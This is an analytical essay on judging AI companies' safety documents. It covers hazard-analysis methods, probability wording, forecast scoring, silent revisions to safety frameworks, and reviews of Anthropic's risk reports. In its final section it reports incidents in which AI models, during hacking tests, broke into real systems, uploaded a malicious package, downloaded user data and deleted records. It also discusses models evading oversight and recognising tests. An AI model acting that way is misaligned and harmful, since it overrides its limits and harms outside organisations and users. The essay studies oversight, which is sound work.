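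Anthropic's better defence is that several of its arguments don't depend on which pathway a model follows. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. If that's right, Anthropic would probably notice a model following an unlisted pathway too. Anthropic also monitors for deception, serious violations of users' intentions and attempts to avoid observation, whatever their purpose. Mowshowitz accepts that a strong and general version of Claim 1 would help in many areas, but he doubts some of the evidence and doesn't think the claim would be enough. The monitoring doesn't cover all use of AI agents within the company, and Claim 1 doesn't help with accidents.

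Claim 1 therefore supports Claim 7 better than the list does, and deserves the closest reading. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The four headings in its section on limitations cover stronger covert abilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests more often than expected, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but none covers a missing pathway. Mowshowitz complains more generally that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. The misalignment rating is an exception, since Anthropic chose the higher rating even though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower one.

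Anthropic had an AI model check the draft for omissions, as it had with its June system card. Mythos 5 did the check in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The check could have found a fact that Anthropic knew and left out, but was less likely to find a danger that nobody there had considered. METR later reviewed the misalignment chapter, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

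### How safety engineers look for missing hazards

Engineers in older industries have developed ways to look for overlooked hazards that rely less on inspiration. In the 1960s, the chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant into sections and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow, temperature and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, for instance, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and what would prevent harm.

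Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method better suited to software and organisations, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it:

- doesn't happen;
- happens when it shouldn't;
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
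- stops too soon or goes on too long.

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is one such control. The first question leads to a search for traffic that the filter doesn't check. Anthropic had such a gap on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. The setting that turned the filters off there also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, and asking the same question about record-keeping might have exposed the connection. Anthropic searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it had rated the risk without knowing about the gap. It has since raised its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low".

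These methods don't guarantee a complete list. If analysts leave the contractors' platforms off the diagram, nobody will ask about them. But a reader who can see the diagram and the questions can look for missing parts, which is easier than thinking of a catastrophe the list omits. Outsiders can't check for omissions this way when a company says only that it considered the risks carefully.

A structured list is also of little use to people who have already decided that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concludes that fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had helped to write the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that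 it was safe enough to fly, and had finished its part about two years before the accident.

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had completed the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports properly.

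The fire hazard was on the list as number 73, one of the hazards that BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. A reader looking only for absent scenarios would have found nothing wrong, so a scenario that a company names but doesn't analyse shouldn't count as argued.

Parts of Anthropic's case also rest on a good record. For instance, it cites experience with earlier models to argue that severe misalignment is unlikely in new ones. The Nimrod's record covered decades of flying, but a new AI model has been in use for only months and can do things its predecessors couldn't. But Anthropic also described its own incidents in detail and raised a rating because of recent ones, which people who have assumed their conclusion don't usually do. Readers can look for similar signs in other documents by checking whether any hazard described there changed a rating, a safeguard or a decision.

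### The objection that no list is complete

A company could reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because a critic can always think of another way a new technology might cause harm.

That's true, but readers can still estimate how incomplete a list is. Software engineers sometimes have two people inspect the same program separately and use the overlap to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose a company lists eight scenarios, an outsider independently lists ten, and five appear on both lists. The company found half of the outsider's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all of them. The estimated total is

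8 × 10 / 5 = 16.

The two lists contain 13 different scenarios between them, so about three are missing from both.

The estimate is rough. AI researchers read the same papers, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated total too low. The number of scenarios also depends on how finely each person divides them. And if a company lists the most serious dangers first, eight of 16 scenarios may account for much more than half of the risk. Even so, low overlap is a good reason to doubt a claim that the list is sufficient.

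A reader can also test a company's list from six months ago by checking whether it covers what has gone wrong since, which is close to the held-out test that Mowshowitz wanted. The deleted jobs would have fitted Anthropic's February description of the danger, which included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but if the deletion was a mistake, it doesn't fit the August one. This suggests that the February description was a better guide to what would go wrong, though the incident was far from a catastrophe and so doesn't prove that the August one missed a catastrophic pathway.

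It's therefore reasonable to expect a company to cover dangers that its rivals assess, that have already happened on a small scale, or that it has included before, but not to foresee everything. It can also make some allowance in its rating for pathways nobody has thought of.

### When a limit of scope becomes misleading

The August report states several of its limits clearly. It assesses misalignment risk only from current models, including ways they could make future models misaligned. Mowshowitz would have liked a forecast but mostly respected that choice. In the security appendix, Anthropic says its protections against model theft aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable government attackers, and that no leading AI developer can currently stop them.

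Given a limit like that, readers who think theft by a government is likely know to give less weight to ratings that depend on Anthropic's safeguards, because a thief could remove them. But elsewhere in the same appendix, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls and redacts its caveats about six of them without identifying the six, so readers can't tell which controls to doubt.

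Limiting a report's scope becomes misleading when the conclusion is broader than the analysis. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic wrote that risks were low "for each of our priority threat models". It then concluded, "With this in mind", that its AI development and deployment passed a societal cost-benefit test. The first statement can defensibly leave out hacking because readers can see from the words "priority threat models" that the list is selective. The second covers all of society's costs and benefits, so it needs an estimate of the harm from hacking, even if that harm falls short of catastrophe.

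Companies can fix this by narrowing the conclusion. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic changed two sections to clarify that they were about failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". The analysis stayed the same, but readers of the original could have thought the conclusion covered much more.

A company can set a rule excluding harms below a certain severity before it has any results, and outsiders can check whether it applies the rule consistently. An exclusion is more suspicious if it first appears after a bad result or an incident that it would cover. The company should then explain why it changed the scope and what the rating would have been under the old scope.

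Some documents state no limits. Mallen found that the cards for Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.1 don't address loss of control. When a card leaves this out, a reader can't tell whether the company judged the danger small or never assessed it. Either way, any reassuring conclusion in the card is evidence only about the scenarios the company examined.

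## Judging whether stated confidence is justified

After describing its evidence, a company usually sums up the danger in a word or two, such as "low" or "very unlikely". To judge whether the evidence justifies the word, readers need to know what probability it stands for, and the people who chose the word may disagree about it.

### What "low" and "unlikely" leave open

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials behind the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant,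 and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

Kent suggested giving each common phrase a range of percentages. American intelligence agencies now have such a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for written analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also has one.

| Term (wording varies slightly) | Kent, 1964 | ICD 203 | IPCC |
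|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but not to an IPCC author. The differences grow when an argument combines several such words. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Neither scale includes "somewhat likely", but suppose it means the same as "likely". Under ICD 203, the chance that such misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is then between

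5% × 20% = 1% and 20% × 45% = 9%.

On the IPCC's scale, the same words could mean anything from 0 to 3.4%. These aren't Anthropic's figures, and how much harm the misalignment did would also matter. But the wording fits both a risk of 0.01% and one of 9%, and most people would accept the first much more readily.

Neither scale was designed for catastrophes. ICD 203 lets an analyst call both a 3% chance of rain and a 3% chance of an accident that kills thousands "remote", though only the second is alarming. The distinctions that matter for catastrophic risk are mostly below 1%, where neither scale separates one in 200 from one in a million. A rating also needs a time period, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

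A statement of confidence also needs to define the event it refers to. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out that "alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, while developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model satisfies set constraints. A company can therefore be justifiably confident that its model is aligned in the narrow sense while readers think it means the broad one.

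### How people read these scales

Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors intended. The estimates often fell outside the IPCC's ranges, even among volunteers who had access to the scale. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu's team repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers matched the scale better when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

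A company that defines "low" in an appendix should therefore repeat the range wherever it gives the rating. The findings also suggest that vague words don't always reassure. If people read "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the writer meant, some will be more worried than the company intended. Kent's official made the opposite mistake and took the risk to be lower than the writer meant.

Numerical probabilities can be more informative than verbal ones, though companies might object that numbers would give a false impression of precision. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested a version of this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to match common verbal scales, including the one for intelligence analysts, made them less accurate, so the original numbers contained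 real information. But forecasters in the tournament could learn from questions that resolved within months, and nobody has had similar practice with AI catastrophes. A wide range, such as 0.1% to 3%, would be more honest than a single figure and still more informative than "low".

### Why likelihood and confidence need separate words

The IPCC has a second scale, for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone might also put the chance that a new drug works at 50% when one more trial could move that estimate to 10% or 90%. ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

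Anthropic's August misalignment rating combines how much danger Anthropic sees with how uncertain it is. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after becoming less certain of its arguments, but a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether it rose for that reason or because Anthropic found more danger.

It was still reasonable to let the doubt raise the rating. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Any argument that a risk is tiny might be wrong, so the total risk is

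(chance the argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong).

Suppose a company's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The total risk is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the company's figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the argument's estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would only reduce the total to about 0.51%. So when a company gives a very small risk, readers should look for an estimate of the chance that its reasoning is wrong.

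Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's choice of "low" for this reason, but he also noticed that a lower rating would have contradicted Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Readers need no technical knowledge to check whether an overall risk rating is lower than the rating for one of its parts.

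### Three questions to ask about a hedge

A hedge can give readers information about a doubt or merely protect the writer from blame. Under ICD 203, analysts should state the causes of their uncertainty, explain how it affects their judgement and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change it. For AI documents, these requirements become three questions:

1. Does the writer say where the doubt comes from?
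2. Does the writer say how far the conclusion could move, and in which direction?
3. Does the writer say what would change it?

"The model may behave in unexpected ways" fails all three tests and would be true of any model. Sentences in actual safety documents usually pass some but not all.

In Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues wrote that they were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The phrase alone is too vague to judge, because "moderately" could mean 70% or 95%, which would make the chance of dangerous goals 30% or 5%. But they also said that this point and a similar one about the model's abilities weren't sufficient on their own, so they analysed the main routes to sabotage individually. Their doubt therefore changed how they built their argument, which a merely decorative hedge would not have done. It makes sense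 to read the surrounding paragraph before dismissing a vague phrase.

A full answer might look like this invented example: "We put the chance that the model has such goals at 5–15%, mainly because it may recognise our tests. We would at least double that estimate if the model behaved worse when it believed nobody was watching."

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The danger could therefore be greater than the evidence proved, but readers can't tell by how much, and OpenAI could have had a lot of evidence that fell just short of definitive. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway, so its decision didn't depend on resolving the doubt. The same wording would be much weaker in an argument for leaving the safeguards off.

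Google DeepMind reported in its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking. It thought a revised version might reach the critical level within the next few months. This answers more of the second question, because it gives a direction and a timeframe and implies that tests of the revised version would show whether the forecast was right. But it doesn't give a probability, so the statement would have been true whether or not the revised version reached the critical level.

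A company can also answer the first question by describing exactly how it looked for a problem. In July 2026, after an AI-run search of about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In September it explained that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The new search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

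A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so finding them is encouraging but not conclusive. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to detect. Anthropic's July statement was specific enough that the company could find the mistake and correct it.

### Why counting hedges fails

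Counting words such as "may" and "possibly" with a computer can't establish whether a document's stated confidence is justified. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, studied online tools that tell developers which parts of the EU's AI law apply to them. They described six AI systems to eight of the tools and searched the 48 resulting reports for 213 words and phrases that express uncertainty. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one, compared with 13% to 23% in standard collections of scientific and other text.

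Tao and colleagues use the count only to screen reports, not to show that the tools were evasive. They note that some hedging is appropriate because the law's application can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. They criticize the reports for often failing to separate doubt about missing facts from conditions that the law imposes. They suggest that a better report would give a provisional conclusion, identify the missing fact behind the doubt, and explain how that fact would affect the answer. Their advice closely matches the second and third questions.

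The averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. The tool with the highest rate produced reports averaging just over three sentences, so a single "may" could change a report's score by about 30 percentage points.

A hedge counter would also give misleading scores to safety documents. "The model cannot help an attacker" contains no hedge and would get a perfect score, however weak the evidence. "There is a 4% chance that the model can help an attacker" contains no hedging word either, although it states the uncertainty exactly. A carefully explained doubt would count the same as a boilerplate caveat. A company could improve its score by deleting its caveats, which would make the document more misleading. Counting words to measure the tone of financial reports has the same weakness.

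### METR's October 2026 review

METR's 20 October 2026 review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August report is a good example of separating likelihood from confidence. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

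METR agreed with Anthropic's rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Good alignment training might carry over to the next model, but that model will probably be more capable. METR's agreement is therefore weaker support for the same rating on later models, even if Anthropic uses the same safeguards.

METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It took on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions unchanged. Some examples missing from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

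Anthropic could reply that "low" doesn't mean ruled out, and that it had listed ways it might be wrong, including that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. That is a fair defence of the overall rating, but a weaker one of the chapter's most confident claims, such as that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

Anthropic supports that claim with four others. They say that such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately harmful training, "somewhat unlikely" to have come from these models' own training, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and each reason alone would lower the chance to 30%. Each then changes the odds by a factor of 3/7, and together they give

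(3/7)^4 ≈ 0.034,

or a chance of about 3%. If all four reasons depend on the same assumption, however, the chance could stay near 30%.

Anthropic's reasons overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed problems in them, and the alignment assessment also depends on Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Mowshowitz adds that a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in tests, so test results are least reliable for such a model. "Very unlikely" may still be right, but readers need to know how much the four reasons overlap before they can accept it.

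The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again made separate judgements. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A document can be right that the risk is low and still be too confident that a threshold hasn't been crossed, so readers should check the two claims separately.

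METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, the report explains that much of the evidence METR couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. If people with the best access remain that unsure, a confident public statement about how fast AI is accelerating AI research needs unusually good support.

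### Why outcomes rarely test a rating

Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because it either rains or it doesn't, usually by the next day. A company that rates the risk of catastrophe "low" gets almost no feedback. Suppose one analyst puts the risk at 1% in each six-month period and another puts it at 5%. After ten periods without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first analyst by

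0.99^10 / 0.95^10 = 0.904 / 0.599 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

After five years, someone who began undecided between the two figures should now be about 60% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take 56 quiet periods, or 28 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but companies replace their models every few months.

A period without incidents is much better evidence against frequent harm than against harm that takes years to appear, such as a flaw that a model hides in safety research. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. If the model had a 20% chance of causing one each week, it would get through eight weeks without any only about 17% of the time, so eight weeks without one would be evidence against a risk that high.

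Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months. Cotra also argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can "cleanly" verify or disprove. Companies could fix this second problem by making smaller predictions, but waiting longer won't fix it.

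### Scoring smaller predictions

A company that thinks catastrophe is unlikely must also have expectations about what will happen in the coming months. It might expect its weapons filter to withstand outside testing, or its next model to fail a certain hacking test. If it publishes probabilities in advance, readers can score them.

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For each prediction, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences:

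Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)^2.

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are five invented predictions by a company and an outside critic:

| Event within six months | Company | Critic | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the weapons filter | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| A search of old transcripts reveals another break-in | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| The next model passes a named hacking test | 70% | 80% | Yes |
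| Outside testers find a hidden goal in the model | 10% | 40% | No |
| The model finishes a week-long research project alone | 5% | 30% | No |

The company's squared errors are 0.81, 0.64, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.0025. They average 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The critic scores 0.18. Nearly all of the company's error comes from the first two events, which it had called improbable. If its probabilities were right and the two events were independent, there was only a 2% chance that both would happen. Five predictions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result would be a good reason to examine the company's other reassuring estimates.

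A company gets its best expected Brier score by publishing the probability it actually believes. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that testers will get past its filter. If it publishes 30%, its expected score on that prediction is 0.21. If it publishes 10% to look safer, its expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse. But the company may care more about looking safe today than about its score in six months.

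The score measures more than calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If testers get past filters in 30% of releases, a company that always says 30% is perfectly calibrated and would average 0.21, but its estimates don't help readers tell a strong filter from a weak one. Suppose half the filters have a 5% chance of failing and half have a 55% chance. A second company that can tell which is which, and reports those chances, would also be calibrated, but it would have a better (lower) average score of about 0.15.

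Organisations that work in secret can keep a record of how accurate their forecasts are. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated, and when their confidence was off, it was mostly too low. Unlike the analysts, AI companies have products to sell, so they might not do as well.

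A company could improve its record by predicting only what it already knows. Twenty predictions at 99% that all come true would earn a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001 without showing how well the company judges uncertain questions. An outsider should therefore choose the questions and judge whether each prediction came true. Scores can be compared fairly only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

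Even a long and excellent forecasting record wouldn't prove that a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is right. A forecaster can be reliable about events with a 20% chance and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about one they put at 0.1%. The record is more useful for detecting overconfidence. If events that a company gives a 10% chance happen a third of the time, readers have an empirical reason to doubt its estimate of "very low" risk as well.

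## Comparing a document with earlier versions, other statements and private evidence

It may take months to learn whether a company's predictions were right, but readers can compare its documents with other evidence straight away. They can look up what the company used to promise and how it describes the same dangers to politicians or investors. Outside reviewers can sometimes see private records that readers can't.

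### Silent revision

When a company revises its safety framework, it usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Few people compare two long documents line by line, so most rely on that account. A material change to a published commitment is a silent revision if the company's account doesn't identify it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks by the twelve developers that had published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had at least two labelled versions to compare: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

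Zhu broke each text into commitments, meaning statements in which the company commits itself to a practice, however weakly. The next step was to trace each commitment into the following version and record whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change counts as material if it alters at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers;
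- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how binding it is, as when "will" becomes "may";
- what the company discloses, and to whom;
- what the company must do after a given result.

Finally, Zhu checked what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change is "announced" if that person would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed. Any other change is silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

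strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes.

For example, OpenAI made 42 material changes between the first two versions of its Preparedness Framework. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and didn't mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 24%.

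| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
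| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes, so they weigh heavily in the totals.

The totals leave out the 88 material changes in xAI's four revisions. xAI published no account of any of these revisions, so Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for them. Counting the changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by explaining nothing, which is a serious drawback if anyone uses the measure to rank companies.

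The totals also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Zhu gives redlined revisions a rate of zero by definition, because readers can see everything that changed. As a check, Zhu traced the redlined revision from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but for readers who saw only the version history and changelog, two of them were silent under the strict standard. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a commitment. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

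### Which changes go unmentioned

Across twelve revisions, including xAI's four, 75% of the material changes other than new commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in another way, but leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share only to 70%. Companies also added 173 commitments. If those are included, about 48% of all the changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

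Companies were less open about these changes than about improvements. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test assumes that changes are independent, and changes in the same revision have the same authors. There were also only 54 strengthenings. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though in one of those seven the gap was just two percentage points.

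Some changes matter a great deal to outsiders. Google DeepMind once described a threshold for automated research as AI "substantially accelerating" progress, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In version 3.0 it dropped the example and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". It said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but outsiders no longer had a number to check this one against. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, then made outside evaluation discretionary without mentioning the change in its twelve-item changelog.

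Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its commitments to pause development unilaterally, but it didn't mention that it was also dropping a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the overall revision as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The need for flexibility may justify weakening a commitment, since a rule can turn out to be pointless or unworkable, but it doesn't justify failing to mention the change.

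Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs leave out changes. The first is that the people who write a changelog may describe a revision by its themes and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why companies leave out many changes, but not why they leave out more of the unflattering ones. The second is that organisations advertise rules they add and say less about those they loosen. Zhu doesn't infer an intent to hide the changes, because the writers may be more enthusiastic about the new material.

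California's law requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring that list too. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. There is no sign that the existing requirement helped, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

### How far to trust the figures

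Zhu had Claude, Anthropic's model, do the first round of coding for all 710 commitments, including Anthropic's own. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also carried out every reliability check, so no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu. Anthropic's larger revision falls in the middle of the table and its earlier one near the bottom, so the results neither show favouritism nor rule it out. Independent human coding would be a better test.

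In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was material was 0.94 and 1.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced", which affects the strict rate.

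The lenient rate is also less reliable than it looks. While re-examining disputed cases, Zhu moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient rate without affecting the strict one. Grouping the changes by section of the framework lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. It's safe to conclude that companies leave many changes out of their accounts, but not to put much weight on the exact percentages.

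Readers interested in a particular promise can avoid most of these problems by comparing its wording in both versions. Saving a copy of each version also helps, because Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version label, twice with material changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

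### Two accounts of the same break-ins

A company's explanation of an event can change as well as its promises. Anthropic's explanation of its models' 2026 break-ins is an example. During the hacking tests, the models had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic describes four incidents:

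- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
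- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic reported the first three incidents on 30 July. According to the trade news site Forkast, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, which it did not regard as "evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, included that quotation in a list of criticisms and added that Anthropic later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed the matter "could have been handled better".

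TechSpot reported that by 31 August Anthropic was describing a "failure of operational security" while acknowledging that its models weren't "perfectly aligned". In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

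Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded tests and edited the evidence the model saw. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual pieces of output from the test to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

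The September findings partly support the sentence Calvin quoted. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. But the letter presents misconfiguration and misalignment as alternatives when both contributed. The misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it went ahead with the attack. "Misaligned goals" is also narrower than misaligned behaviour, a distinction a politician could easily have missed.

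Other evidence counted against blaming the configuration alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in this case.

Anthropic based its July explanation on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It later acknowledged that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that evidence alone. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a good reason to publish an incomplete analysis, but it could have said that it didn't yet know why the models acted as they did. The explanation it gave instead was more convenient for the company, because a test is much easier to repair than a model's behavior.

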